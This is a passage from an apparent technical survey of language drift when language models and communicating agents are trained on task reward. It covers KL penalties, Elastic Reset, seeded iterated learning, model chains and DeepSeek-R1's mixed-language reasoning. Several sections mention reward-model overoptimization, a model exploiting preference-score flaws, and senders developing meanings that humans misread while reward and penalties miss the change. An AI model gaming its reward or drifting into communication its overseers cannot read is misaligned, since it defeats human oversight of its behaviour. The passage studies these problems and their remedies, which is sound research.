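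Training with fixed receivers has nevertheless helped human listeners. In *Cross-Domain Image Captioning with Discriminative Finetuning*, Dessì, Bevilacqua and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a captioner with rewards from a frozen CLIP model. With the tuned captions, people found the right picture among ten similar ones 47.6% of the time, compared with 36.2% before fine-tuning and 42.8% with the original human captions. The human captions came from web pages and were often vague. One called a picture "digital art", where the tuned captioner described a boy in a pond. Measured by BLEU, the tuned captions had moved well away from the human ones, so here some drift from the training text made the messages more useful. Dessì and colleagues suggest switching between several receivers during training to avoid overfitting to one. *Discriminability objective for training descriptive captions* (2018)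 had also reported that people could identify pictures more easily after similar training, though the captions seemed somewhat less fluent.

The choice of distractors affects which captions earn a reward from a fixed receiver. *LineupRL* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to describe charts of data over time, rewarding it when a frozen language model could use the caption to pick the right series from four. When the distractors were random, captions could earn a nearly perfect reward by stating the rough level of the data. When the distractors had similar averages and ranges to the right series, the captions had to describe the shape of the curve. These captions worked better with two receivers not used in training, though the researchers did not test them with people.

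In *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze*, Wright and Suhr (2026) tested their senders with people, who listened to a description of an object in a photograph and clicked on the object they thought it meant. Rewarding a modern vision-language model for success with a frozen receiver raised its success with people from 75.2% to 86.0% and lengthened its average description from 15.4 to 18.1 words. Another version was rewarded for each word that moved the receiver's guess closer to the object. Its descriptions averaged only 4.4 words and worked well with a separate machine receiver, but people succeeded 73.9% of the time, slightly less than before training.

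The researchers then gave the same word-by-word reward using a receiver that had learned to predict where people look as they listen. The resulting descriptions averaged 4.0 words and succeeded 75.5% of the time, compared with 3.4 words and 92.5% for descriptions written by people.

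## Holding agents to human data

Researchers can use pictures and frozen receivers to test what a message conveys. Supervised anchoring instead keeps agents' wording close to that of humans, through continued training on human data or a KL penalty. Researchers must still decide how much human data to use and when.

*On the Interaction Between Supervision and Self-Play in Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) compared several schedules for combining imitation with self-play, in which agents practise with each other for task reward.

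### Imitation before practice

The experiments used two games. In the first, a sender sees an object with six properties, each with ten possible values, and sends six words from a vocabulary of 60. The receiver has to reconstruct the object. The target language is artificial, with one word for each value. In the second game, the sender describes a photograph in English, using a vocabulary of only 100 words, and the receiver has to pick it out from nine others.

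In both games, the researchers measured how well the receiver understood new examples from an expert sender that used the target language correctly. They left training senders to later work. Their results are therefore better evidence of whether an agent still understands human language than of whether it still writes it.

Lowe and colleagues tested whether agents could invent a language first and learn to translate it into a human one later, as some researchers had hoped. They held back different shares of the human examples until after self-play, and agents did best in both games when no examples were held back.

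A smaller game, with one property, ten values and ten words, shows why. Some agents learned a few words from examples and then practised. They assigned the remaining words to the remaining values, since a code with two words for one value and none for another loses reward. Other agents practised first and invented a complete code. The later examples corrected individual words but broke the code as a whole. For example, if the agents' seventh word meant red and the examples taught them that the first word means red, both words would now mean red, and the value the first word used to name would have no word.

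Agents that start with self-play also often fail to develop any code, because a receiver does best to ignore meaningless messages and the sender then has no reason to improve them. The codes that do develop are unlike the target language. But even invented languages with exactly the target's structure were a poor start. An agent trained first on 50 such languages, written by the researchers, needed three times as many examples to reach 95% accuracy as one that began with the target language.

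### Alternating between the two

In the photograph game, imitation followed by self-play did much worse than the other schedules, which kept returning to the human captions. It should have been enough if self-play only fills gaps. One of the other schedules chose at random between an imitation update and a self-play update at each step. Another started with imitation and then alternated between blocks of each. Two more alternated in the same way but froze the sender during self-play, one always and the other about half the time.

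Freezing the sender helped slightly, perhaps because it reduced drift, but the differences among these schedules were small. Lowe and colleagues doubt that the same ranking would hold in other games.

During alternating training, the receiver's understanding of English usually fell after a block of self-play. The next block of imitation raised it above its earlier level. Lowe and colleagues explain this by treating the captions and the game as two constraints on the language. Many languages fit the captions and many let the agents succeed at the game, but fewer do both, and alternation gradually moves the agents toward the languages that do.

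This looks more encouraging than the picture-describing experiments, where mixing captions with reward made the sender less useful to people, but the results are compatible because they concern different agents. A receiver that keeps training on human captions has to keep understanding them, whereas a sender can keep producing likely captions in general while learning to choose the ones its own partner responds to.

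Lowe and colleagues estimate that a clever learner could work out all 60 words of the artificial language from 14 hand-picked examples, though the method they describe seems to need 18, because each of the later examples determines only six words. With fewer than 17 examples before self-play, their networks did no better than with imitation alone. In the photograph game, self-play improved on imitation with both 1,000 and 10,000 captions, but the larger set brought the agents noticeably closer to English.

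Even 10,000 captions leave parts of the language unspecified, and different agents fill these in differently. The researchers therefore trained 50 pairs of agents separately, from different random starting weights, and then trained one new receiver to imitate the predictions of all 50 receivers. The new receiver was clearly better at interpreting the expert's messages than a receiver from a single run. Taking a vote among all 50 receivers worked better still, but required running 50 networks.

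Unlike the members of Agarwal and colleagues' communities, who had to stay intelligible to several partners, these pairs never played with one another. The benefit probably comes from averaging. All the runs share what they learned from the captions, while their guesses about the rest differ and tend to cancel out.

Chatbot developers have used a similar mixture. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) describes a version that adds a term for predicting ordinary pretraining text to the reward objective. The *Qwen Technical Report* (2023) warns that giving this term too much weight hinders learning from the reward, while too little weight barely protects the model's other abilities.

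### What a KL penalty can prevent

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents the KL penalty as a typical part of training on human preferences. The model usually gets its reward at the end of a response, while the penalty applies to every token.

The penalty is good at suppressing text that the reference model would almost never write. Suppose the reference model produces gibberish with probability one in a million, and training keeps the average KL divergence at or below 1. The trained model can then produce gibberish at most about 10% of the time, because a higher rate alone would push the divergence above 1.

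It also makes a scrambled version of English score lower than the original when both earn the same task reward.

The penalty is less useful when a change earns extra reward, because the penalty's size does not depend on how the change affects meaning. For example, a sender might name the animal in a picture. The table gives its word probabilities for a picture of a cat before training and after each of two possible changes.

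| Word | Starting sender | After switching to nicknames | After swapping "cat" and "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "cat" | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| "kitty" | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| "dog" | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

For a picture of a dog, the probabilities are the same with the animals exchanged and "doggy" as the nickname. In both changes, one word falls from 0.90 to 0.05 and another rises from 0.05 to 0.90, so the divergence from the starting sender is

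$$0.9\ln\frac{0.90}{0.05}+0.05\ln\frac{0.05}{0.90}=0.85\ln 18\approx 2.46.$$

With $\beta=0.1$, the penalty lowers the reward by about 0.25 for each change. A receiver that has adapted to the sender picks the right animal 95% of the time in all three cases. A person would be right 95% of the time with the starting sender or the nicknames, but only 10% of the time after the swap. Neither the task reward nor the penalty distinguishes the harmless change from the harmful one. If either change also raised the task reward by more than 0.25, it would be worth making. In the strategy game, building spearmen when the order was for swordmen was a mistranslation that did bring a gain.

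Averaging can hide such a swap. If only one picture in a hundred shows a cat or a dog, the swap adds about 0.025 to the average divergence. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) similarly warn in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that very small, well-targeted changes could substantially alter a model's behaviour while adding little KL divergence.

The result is worse if the reference model does not receive the picture as input, like the language model that Lee and colleagues used to reward fluency. Suppose cats and dogs are equally common and the reference model reflects only how often the starting sender uses each word. Swapping "cat" and "dog" leaves those frequencies unchanged and adds nothing to the penalty, while switching to nicknames adds about 2.5 because "kitty" and "doggy" were rare.

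One remedy is to account for the meanings of tokens when measuring the distance between distributions. *Semantic-aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Na, Na et al., 2026) replaces KL divergence with a version of the Wasserstein distance. This is the least movement of probability needed to turn one distribution into another, with each move weighted by how far apart the two tokens are in the model's own numerical representation of tokens. Moving probability from "cat" to "kitten" should then count for less than moving the same amount from "cat" to "table".

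With a small model, GPT-4 preferred the results of training with the new penalty to those of KL-penalized training 61% of the time for summaries and 62% for dialogue. With a larger model, it preferred them 53% of the time for summaries. These tests measured preference, not whether words had swapped meanings. "Cat" and "dog" appear in similar sentences, so their representations may well be close together. If so, the new penalty for swapping them would also be small.

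The strength of the penalty also matters. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that human ratings were best with a penalty coefficient $\beta$ of about 0.01 to 0.02, and poor at $\beta=0$ and $\beta=2$. The *Qwen Technical Report* found a KL penalty sufficient to protect common-sense knowledge and reading comprehension, but excludes coding and mathematics from this finding.

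Gao and colleagues question whether the penalty does more than slow training down. They trained language models on scores from smaller reward models and used a large reward model in place of human judgement. The large model's score depended only on how far the language model had moved from its starting point, whatever the penalty. In their experiments, adding a penalty had the same effect as stopping earlier, although they caution that this may depend on the training settings.

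### Resetting the model

Elastic Reset, the method that Noukhovitch and colleagues proposed in 2023, lets the model drift and periodically moves it back. It works as follows:

1. Copy the starting weights $\theta_0$ twice, as the model in training, $\theta$, and a running average, $\bar\theta$.
2. After each update of $\theta$, move the average slightly toward it: $\bar\theta\leftarrow\eta\bar\theta+(1-\eta)\theta$, with $\eta$ at 0.99 or 0.995.
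3. After a fixed number of updates, replace $\theta$ with $\bar\theta$, and then set $\bar\theta$ back to $\theta_0$.
4. Continue training from the new $\theta$ and repeat.

Some training methods also use a value function, a network that predicts the eventual reward from unfinished text. Elastic Reset does not reset this network. Noukhovitch and colleagues think that a poor value function causes needless drift early in training, and that a model restarted with a better one can reach the same reward more directly. In a separate test, training reached the same reward with less drift when the value function kept learning than when it was frozen.

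Under the published settings for the translation game, the second reset, which sets the average back to $\theta_0$, should have made no difference by the time of the next reset. With $\eta$ at 0.99 and 23,000 updates between resets, the starting weights would by then make up a share of only $0.99^{23000}$, or about $10^{-100}$, of the average. Omitting the second reset did leave the scores almost unchanged in this game. In the film-review task, however, it helped at high rewards, which is hard to explain unless the program updated the average less often than the paper describes. Averaging recent weights probably helps by itself, since it smooths out noise from individual updates.

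### Comparing whole training runs

Earlier studies often trained every method for the same number of updates and compared the final scores. Noukhovitch and colleagues object that this number is arbitrary, because reward training has no natural end point and researchers stop it before the drift becomes too severe.

The same translation game has produced very different amounts of drift. With the older kind of network that Lee and colleagues used, Noukhovitch and colleagues found that plain REINFORCE lowered English BLEU by only 2.6 points, compared with nearly 15 in the earlier study. They suspect that previous runs continued long after the German translations had stopped improving, which added drift for no benefit.

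They propose a graph called a Pareto frontier. For each task score a method reaches during training, the graph shows its best language score at that level. A method is clearly better if its curve is higher at every task score. If the curves cross, the choice depends on how much drift a user will accept. The graph has the same weaknesses as its measures, so a frontier drawn with BLEU can't show that a fluent message has acquired a private meaning.

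### Results in three tasks

In the main version of the translation game, Noukhovitch and colleagues used transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. The table gives final BLEU scores.

| Training | German (task) | English (language) |
|---|---|---|
| Before joint training | 23.8 | 36.2 |
| Frozen sender | 30.8 | 36.3 |
| REINFORCE | 33.2 | 29.6 |
| REINFORCE with supervised term | 32.2 | 35.2 |
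| REINFORCE with KL penalty | 33.2 | 30.8 |
| REINFORCE with Elastic Reset | 32.9 | 36.3 |

The supervised term preserved most of the English but gave up a point of German, while the KL penalty did the reverse. Elastic Reset kept nearly all of the German gain with no net loss of English, and its frontier was above the others throughout. (The researchers also tried seeded iterated learning but could not reproduce its published gains.)

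The comparison is somewhat unfair to KL penalties because the reference model, like Lee and colleagues' language model, was not given the French sentence and so could not penalize a fluent mistranslation. Using a frozen copy of the sender as the reference model would have been a stronger test.

The film-review task did use such a copy. GPT-2, a small language model, had to continue film reviews as positively as possible, and a classifier scored the sentiment from 0 to 1. The reward came from the text itself, unlike in the translation game. Sentiment rose from 0.489 to 0.596 with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, and a KL penalty, and to 0.611 with Elastic Reset and a much weaker penalty.

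Noukhovitch and colleagues measured drift by the model's perplexity on real reviews, which rose from 32.45 to 33.45 with PPO and to 33.32 with Elastic Reset. The difference between the two methods is smaller than the variation between runs, so Elastic Reset's better frontier is stronger evidence for it than the final scores. Perplexity can also miss a lot of drift. If a model wrote one stock rave review half the time and otherwise behaved as before, each real review would lose at most half its probability, and perplexity on a 100-word review would rise by only about 0.7%.

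In this task, stronger KL penalties gave PPO a better frontier but slowed its training. Noukhovitch and colleagues judged success by the same classifier that supplied the reward, so this result need not contradict Gao and colleagues. They also saw the training reward improve at a given KL distance, but found no such improvement in scores from the separate model that stood in for human judgement.

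The largest test used LLaMA-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, to answer technical questions. A reward model trained on Stack Exchange upvotes predicted which answers people preferred. Both methods in the table used the same KL penalty coefficient.

| Model | Gain in reward | Perplexity on human answers | Programming problems solved at first try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 0 | 4.43 | 11.0% |
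| PPO | 0.81 | 4.62 | 7.8% |
| PPO with Elastic Reset | 0.96 | 4.57 | 11.0% |

The programming result is the most useful because it measures an ability that the reward did not directly score. PPO lost more than a quarter of that ability, while Elastic Reset lost none. At low rewards, though, Elastic Reset was no better than PPO and sometimes slightly worse. The researchers chose when to reset by judging when the model seemed to be overfitting. They did not test whether people found the answers easier to understand.

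### Letting the reference move

Other researchers use the running average as the reference model for the KL penalty. Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024) did this in *WARP* when they trained the seven-billion-parameter Gemma, a Google language model, with a reward model of human preferences. With the starting model as the reference, a strong penalty soon stopped the reward from rising. The moving reference allowed higher rewards at the same distance from the starting model.

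However, a moving reference mainly limits how quickly a model changes, so many small steps can still take it far from human language. To counter this, Ramé and colleagues combine separately trained models, then move the result most of the way back to the starting model before another round. The mix is typically 70% starting weights and 30% trained weights. In side-by-side comparisons with other language models, their models stopped improving after the third round.

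In *EMA Policy Gradient*, Zhang and Ba (2026) use a running-average reference when training models to reason. However, *Echo Chamber* (2025) found that small models learned mathematics about equally well with a weak KL penalty or none.

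## Seeded iterated learning

Lu and colleagues proposed seeded iterated learning, which needs neither human data nor a reference model after pretraining. A copy of the agents trains on task reward for a while, and the original sender then learns from the copy's messages. The idea comes from research on how human languages evolve.

### Why relearning favours regular languages

In iterated learning, each learner learns a language from someone who learned it the same way. *Spontaneous evolution of linguistic structure* (Kirby, 2001) simulated this process without natural selection or any reward for communicating well. The language started with no structure but still evolved considerably as learners passed it on.

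In *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure*, Kirby (2017) attributes this to a *bottleneck*, meaning that learners have to reconstruct a whole language from a sample of it. They can work out a regular pattern from a few examples, but they have to encounter an arbitrary word to learn it.

Experiments with people have shown the same effect. *Iterated learning and the evolution of language* (Kirby, Griffiths and Smith, 2014) describes one that used 27 moving pictures, combining three shapes, three colours and three motions. Each person learned made-up labels for some of the pictures and then had to name them all, and the next person learned from some of those answers. The labels were random at first, but by the tenth generation of one chain they were built from meaningful parts. For example, "nehoplo" meant a black circle bouncing and "lakipilu" meant a blue triangle looping.

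Suppose each learner sees 14 of the 27 labels, chosen at random. An arbitrary label disappears the first time a learner doesn't see it, so its chance of lasting ten generations is about 1 in 700. But once the prefix "ne-" means black, it occurs in nine labels, and the chance that a learner sees none of them is only about 1 in 6,600.

This process makes a language regular but doesn't necessarily keep it English. Kirby and colleagues also review a proof about learners who follow Bayes' rule, combining the examples they see with a prior preference for some languages over others. If each learner picks a language at random in proportion to its probability, the chain eventually produces languages in proportion to the prior, whatever language it started with. If learners tend to pick the most probable language instead, the chain exaggerates their prior preferences. A chain that started in English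 would therefore stay in English only if the learners' prior favoured it.

Chazelle and Wang (2016), in *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning*, found that a chain can avoid this and sustain its language if each training session is slightly longer than the last. Lu and colleagues were encouraged by this line of work, but they changed the learner's starting point instead of lengthening the sessions, because longer sessions might have made their networks overfit.

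### The procedure

The method begins with a sender and receiver pretrained on human language, which become the first students. Each generation then goes as follows:

1. Copy the student sender and receiver to make a pair of teachers.
2. Train both teachers on the task reward for $k_1$ steps.
3. Have the teacher sender label a set of game inputs by writing the message it considers most probable for each one.
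4. Train the student sender to imitate these messages for $k_2$ steps.
5. Train the student receiver on the task for $k_2'$ steps while the student sender stays fixed, so that the receiver adapts to the new messages.
6. Replace the teachers with fresh copies of the students and repeat.

In the translation game, $k_1$ was 4,000, $k_2$ was 200 and $k_2'$ was 300. The student sender never trains on reward directly, so it can learn about the game only from the teacher's messages.

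In Kirby's simulations, the bottleneck is a shortage of examples. Neural networks are much worse than an ideal learner at inferring general rules from a few examples, so Lu and colleagues limit the number of training steps instead. This gives the student less opportunity to memorize the teacher's habits.

"Seeded" refers to the students' starting weights. Earlier work on invented languages gave each new student random weights, but a random network is not biased toward English. Here the first student starts from the pretrained model, and each later student starts from the previous one. The researchers also tried restarting every student from the pretrained weights, which is closer to the theory, but the task score soon stopped rising.

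### A language with 25 words

The first test was a smaller version of the object game that Lowe and colleagues used. The sender described an object with five properties, each with five possible values, and the correct language had one word for each value. Pretraining covered only 10 of the 3,125 possible objects, because with more, the agents mastered the language and it didn't drift. The agents then practised on 30 objects, and the researchers tested them on the rest.

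After pretraining, the sender chose the right word about 65% of the time. Ordinary reward training and mixed training, which adds the supervised term to the reward objective, both improved on this. With both methods, however, the receiver recovered more properties than the sender named correctly, so it had evidently learned what some of the wrong words stood for. In one example of drift, the sender gradually replaced the correct word for a value with the neighbouring word in the vocabulary. Seeded iterated learning scored clearly higher than the other methods on both language and task.

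When the teachers' reward training was too short, imitation kept interrupting the agents before they had learned much about the game, and when it was too long, the teachers had already drifted by the time they labelled the data.

### Mixed training and iterated learning in translation

In Lu and colleagues' main test, the French–English–German translation game, ordinary reward training raised German BLEU by 11.32 points but badly damaged the English. Seeded iterated learning raised German BLEU by 12.6 points and kept the English at its original level.

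The table gives each run's results at the point where its German was best. Here $\alpha$ is the weight of the supervised term, and a lower negative log-likelihood means more probable English.

| Training | German BLEU | English BLEU | Negative log-likelihood | Picture retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before joint training | 15.7 | 29.4 | 2.49 | 21.9% |
| Frozen sender | 22.0 | 29.4 | 2.49 | 21.9% |
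| Reward only | 27.1 | 14.5 | 5.33 | 9.7% |
| Mixed, $\alpha=0.1$ | 27.4 | 19.2 | 4.05 | 13.6% |
| Mixed, $\alpha=1$ | 27.4 | 29.7 | 2.59 | 23.7% |
| Mixed, $\alpha=5$ | 24.6 | 30.8 | 2.51 | 23.5% |
| Seeded iterated learning | 28.3 | 29.4 | 2.15 | 21.7% |

In mixed training, raising the weight $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 1 improves English by more than 10 points and barely lowers German. Raising it from 1 to 5 improves English by only 1.1 points and lowers German by 2.7. Only this second range fits Lu and colleagues' description of mixed training as an inherent trade-off, in which a low weight favours the task and a high weight favours the language. With $\alpha=1$, mixed training did slightly better than seeded iterated learning on English BLEU and 2 points better on picture retrieval. Seeded iterated learning did about 1 point better on German and produced more probable English.

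That advantage may also depend on the implementation, since Noukhovitch and colleagues could not reproduce the method's gains.

Seeded iterated learning prevented the large loss of meaning that came with ordinary training, but picture retrieval, the measure of semantic drift, was no better than before the game. Some of the sender's messages were still nonsense, such as "a man that the datawall of the datad" for a man in a harness climbing a rock wall. The researchers found that rare words still caused drift.

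Human judgements raise some doubt about the gain in fluency too. Twenty-two people compared pairs of English sentences from different senders, with or without the French original. When they could see the French, they preferred the sender trained with seeded iterated learning to the pretrained sender 60% of the time. Without the French, they leaned toward the pretrained sender, although its English was less probable under the language model. Neither difference was statistically significant. People clearly preferred both senders to the one trained only on reward.

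A KL penalty did surprisingly badly in the same game, with lower scores than plain reward training in both languages. The reference model $Q$ was a caption model that did not receive the French. If $P$ is the sender's distribution over messages, the divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=-H(P)-\mathbb{E}_{m\sim P}[\log Q(m)],$$

where $H(P)$ is the entropy, which is high when the sender spreads its probability over many messages. Reducing the divergence therefore rewards variety as well as fluency. But only a few English sentences are good translations of a given French one, and the penalty reaches zero only if the sender ignores the French and writes captions at random. Dropping the entropy term leaves a fluency reward like Lee and colleagues'. With this change the agents did better than with plain reward training, though they still drifted more than with seeded iterated learning.

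### Does imitation filter out the drift?

Lu and colleagues think the student learns the regular parts of the teacher's language during the imitation step but misses the irregular habits the teacher has just picked up. They report three tests of this.

After imitation, the student's English was more probable under the language model than its teacher's in most generations, even though the student had trained only on the teacher's messages. This fits the filter account, but incomplete copying is a simpler explanation. The student starts from the weights the teacher had before its reward training and trains for only 200 steps to imitate the teacher. Even if it copied everything equally, it would end up less drifted than the teacher if the copying was incomplete.

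Incomplete copying can't explain the whole result, because the final sender's English was more probable than the pretrained sender's (2.15 against 2.49). Something must have pushed the language toward common patterns. It could be the bottleneck or the labels, since the teacher generates only its most probable message each time and the student is never trained on the less likely ones.

In the toy game, very long imitation with ordinary labels did no harm, even at large values of $k_2$, although the filter account predicts that the student would eventually copy the teacher's irregularities as well. When the researchers instead had the student match the teacher's full probabilities for every word, longer imitation did lower the language score. Full probabilities carry much more information than a single label. If a teacher gives the right word a probability of 0.6 and a drifted alternative 0.4,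 the label contains only the right word, while the full distribution also teaches the student the alternative. The single label is therefore also a bottleneck, but it protects English only while the teacher still gives the right word the highest probability.

Finally, the researchers stopped the procedure after 20,000, 40,000 or 60,000 steps and continued with ordinary reward training. Each time, the English score began to fall sharply while the German score kept rising. The students' English was still not stable under reward, and only repeated imitation had kept it from drifting.

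### Late collapse and the combined method

Each run in the table of translation results stops at its best German score, so the table can miss what happens afterwards. A follow-up paper, *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020), found that mixed training eventually failed. Its English score held up for about 150,000 steps and then dropped suddenly, and the drop was reproducible. A larger $\alpha$ delayed the collapse but lowered the German score.

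They looked for a cause in the two parts of the training objective. The human data came from TED talks and the game used picture captions, so the two parts might require different changes to the sender. They measured the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which is positive when a small step that improves one objective also improves the other, and negative when it makes the other worse. The cosine stayed around zero early in training and turned negative at about the point where the English collapsed. The timing suggests a conflict between the objectives, but it doesn't show whether the conflict or the collapse came first. If the sender had started to drift for some other reason, the gradient from the human data would also oppose the gradient from the reward.

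Seeded iterated learning did not collapse, but its sender gave human-written English translations much lower probability than the sender from mixed training did. Its own sentences were still fluent as measured by the language model, so it had probably narrowed its English to a smaller set of wordings. Training on only the most probable message could easily cause this.

The combined method, supervised seeded iterated learning (SSIL), adds human data to the teacher's training and leaves the student's training alone:

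$$\mathcal L_{\text{teacher}}=\mathcal L_{\text{game}}+\alpha\,\mathcal L_{\text{human}},\qquad \mathcal L_{\text{student}}=\mathcal L_{\text{imitation}}.$$

The teacher drifts less before it labels the data, and the student still has a single objective. With $\alpha=0.5$, SSIL matched the other methods on German, ended with the highest English BLEU and did not collapse. It gave human translations a higher probability than seeded iterated learning did, but a lower one than mixed training did.

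Lu and colleagues also tried mixing the human sentences with the teacher's messages in the student's training data. This method was unstable, and even its best setting did not match SSIL. They suggest that mixing two kinds of English makes it harder for the student to learn regularities.

SSIL loses part of the original method's appeal because it needs the human data throughout. It also took 24 hours to run 200,000 steps, the same as mixed training, while seeded iterated learning took 18.

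### Chains of language models

Current language models often train on text that they or their predecessors wrote, which makes iterated learning hard to avoid. In *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024) applied the Bayesian theory to such models. If every model in the chain starts with the same prior and adopts the most probable hypothesis, the chain converges to a hypothesis that is at least a local maximum of the prior. Filtering what passes between generations changes the outcome only by ruling out hypotheses that fail the filter.

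They tested this with a puzzle about which objects turn on a light. A model inferred a rule from examples and used it to write new examples. A fresh copy of the model then inferred a rule from those new examples. To create a bias, the researchers named one object "screen" and told the models to turn off the screen after the experiment. This made the models more inclined to conclude that the screen did not turn on the light.

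With one version of GPT-3.5, the final rule fitted an average of 4.8 of the 8 original examples. When an external program checked each generation's rule against those examples and the model revised it, the average rose to 7.7. But the share of chains that ended with the biased conclusion about the screen also rose, from 70% to 80%, and the check did not reduce it in any of the four models tested. The original examples were compatible with that conclusion, so the check could not rule it out. Similarly, a test of task success cannot detect language drift when a drifted message works as well as an English one.

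The same thing happened in ordinary chatbot training. Ren and colleagues repeatedly trained a small model on its own responses, ranked for helpfulness by another language model, and the responses kept getting longer. Prompting the ranking model to prefer concise answers slowed the growth, but someone had to notice the bias before they could correct for it.

In *Collaborative meaning-making*, Kouwenhoven (2025), working with Max Peeperkorn and Tessa Verhoef, tested what language models favour when they have no human language to preserve. They ran six chains of eight generations, with a pair of Llama-3 70B agents in each generation. The agents had to name 27 combinations of shape, colour and number using invented words such as "watopo". They learned the vocabulary from examples in their prompts, without any change to their weights, and then used it in a referential game. Part of the more structured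 of the two agents' vocabularies then passed to the next pair.

The languages quickly became easier for the models to learn, as they do in experiments with people. However, the words got longer, and the share of distinct words fell from 71% to 52%, so more meanings shared a word. Even before the chains began, the best-structured language used "ginupitite" for three items of one shape whether they were orange, green or blue. Success in the game hardly changed, from 77% in the first generation to 79% in the last.

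Human languages tend toward short words because people have limited memories, and they avoid too much ambiguity because speakers need to be understood. Kouwenhoven suggests that the models faced little of either pressure. The whole vocabulary fitted easily in the prompt, and a note there about whether the last exchange had succeeded may not have been enough to discourage ambiguity. The models also always produced their most probable word, which could have made accidental repetitions spread. *Shaping Shared Languages* (2025) argues that the drift people describe in models trained on their own output is adaptation to the preferences of models rather than humans.

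These chains started from random syllables, so they show which languages the models tend toward, not how fast the models would drift from English. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) started from ordinary text. In each of ten generations, it fine-tuned the same seven-billion-parameter base model on 50,000 passages written by the previous generation's model, with no task reward.

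The English became more regular, with the share of regular forms in a set of verbs rising from 62% to 87%. Rare irregular forms disappeared first. "Wringed" had replaced "wrung" by the third generation, while "went" mostly survived to the tenth. Constructions that depend on context, such as rhetorical questions, disappeared much earlier on average than simple sentence patterns.

The researchers also measured how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar structures. This score rose from 0.41 to 0.47 over three generations and then fell to 0.31. The early rise resembles the gain in fluency under seeded iterated learning, and the later fall is a reason not to assume that such a gain will last. An important difference is that each of Lu and colleagues' students continues from the previous student instead of returning to the base model.

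Filtering helped when it tested whether the text conveyed anything. A larger language model scored each passage on tasks such as answering questions from it, and the researchers kept the best 70%. After ten generations, the structure score was 0.48, compared with 0.33 when they kept a random 70%, which was about the same as using no filter.

Guo and colleagues take this as evidence that communication sustains the structure of language. But the filtered text also differed from human writing. Its structure score was above the human average of 0.43, and 71% of its verb forms were regular, compared with 61% in human writing. The filter selected passages that another model could use, and "wringed" is as easy to understand as "wrung". The filter's criterion matters just as much when developers retrain a reasoning model on selected samples of its own output, as DeepSeek did with R1.

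## DeepSeek-R1 and mixed-language reasoning

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released two reasoning models, R1-Zero and R1. DeepSeek put almost no constraints on the wording of R1-Zero's reasoning but took several steps to make R1's readable. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes both models. The version published in *Nature* that September, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), gives more detail.

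### Training R1-Zero on answers and format

Both models started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model trained only to predict text, mostly in Chinese and English. Developers usually fine-tune such a model on example answers before using reinforcement learning. DeepSeek skipped this step for R1-Zero because it suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model could discover.

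DeepSeek prompted the model to put its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another. The reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct answer and one for using the markers, and neither part scored the reasoning itself. To check correctness, a program compared mathematical answers with the known solutions and ran code on test cases.

The training algorithm, GRPO, compares responses to the same question. The model writes 16 responses, and a response with reward $r_i$ gets the weight

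$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}.$$

As in REINFORCE, every token in a response gets the same weight. If 4 of the 16 responses are correct and all 16 use the markers properly, the weight is about +1.7 for each correct response and about −0.6 for each wrong one. The weights are the same whether the reasoning is in English, Chinese or both.

DeepSeek used a KL penalty, but with a coefficient of only 0.001, and it replaced the reference model with the latest version of R1-Zero every 400 steps. Training lasted 10,400 steps, so the reference changed about 25 times and the penalty did little to keep the model near its starting point.

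R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The January paper gave the second figure as 71.0%. Its reasoning became much longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. In one solution, an intermediate version interrupted its algebra with "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here."

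The reasoning was also hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. Guo and colleagues call the mixing occasional but give no rate. The mixing doesn't fit neatly into the usual three kinds of drift, because the words can keep their ordinary meanings and someone who reads both languages may follow the argument easily. DeepSeek suspects that it comes from the base model's training data. If so, it would partly be an existing tendency that the reward failed to discourage.

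### The five stages of R1

DeepSeek trained R1 as follows:

1. Fine-tune V3-Base on a few thousand readable examples of reasoning, which DeepSeek calls cold-start data.
2. Train the result by reinforcement learning, with an added reward for keeping to one language.
3. Sample several responses per question from that model and discard the wrong or unreadable ones.
4. Fine-tune the original V3-Base on about 600,000 of the remaining responses, together with about 200,000 examples of other tasks.
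5. Train this new model by reinforcement learning on both reasoning problems and general requests.

The readable examples in the first stage came largely from R1-Zero. According to the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), DeepSeek kept R1-Zero's correct and reasonably readable responses and had them rewritten. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a more conversational style, a language model rewrote more using their versions as examples, and people checked the results. To remove language mixing, DeepSeek prompted its V3 chatbot to translate the reasoning into the language of the question.

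DeepSeek describes its motive as "primarily product-driven," explaining that users prefer reasoning in the first person and in a single language. It also warns that users may trust this reasoning more than they should, because its style reflects the company's design choices.

Even with the language reward in the second stage, DeepSeek still found the model's output "sometimes chaotic and difficult to read", so it removed responses with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. The final dataset had 804,745 examples, including about 395,000 in mathematics, 211,000 in programming and 178,000 general requests.

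The last stage of training took 1,700 steps. DeepSeek added general requests, scored by models of human preferences, only in the final 400 because longer training on those scores made the model more likely to exploit their flaws. DeepSeek scored helpfulness on the final summary alone, and harmlessness on both the reasoning and the summary.

The table gives percentage scores on two mathematics competitions (AIME and the Chinese CNMO), graduate-level science questions (GPQA), programming problems (LiveCodeBench) and instruction following (IF-Eval).

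| Model | AIME | CNMO | GPQA | LiveCodeBench | IF-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
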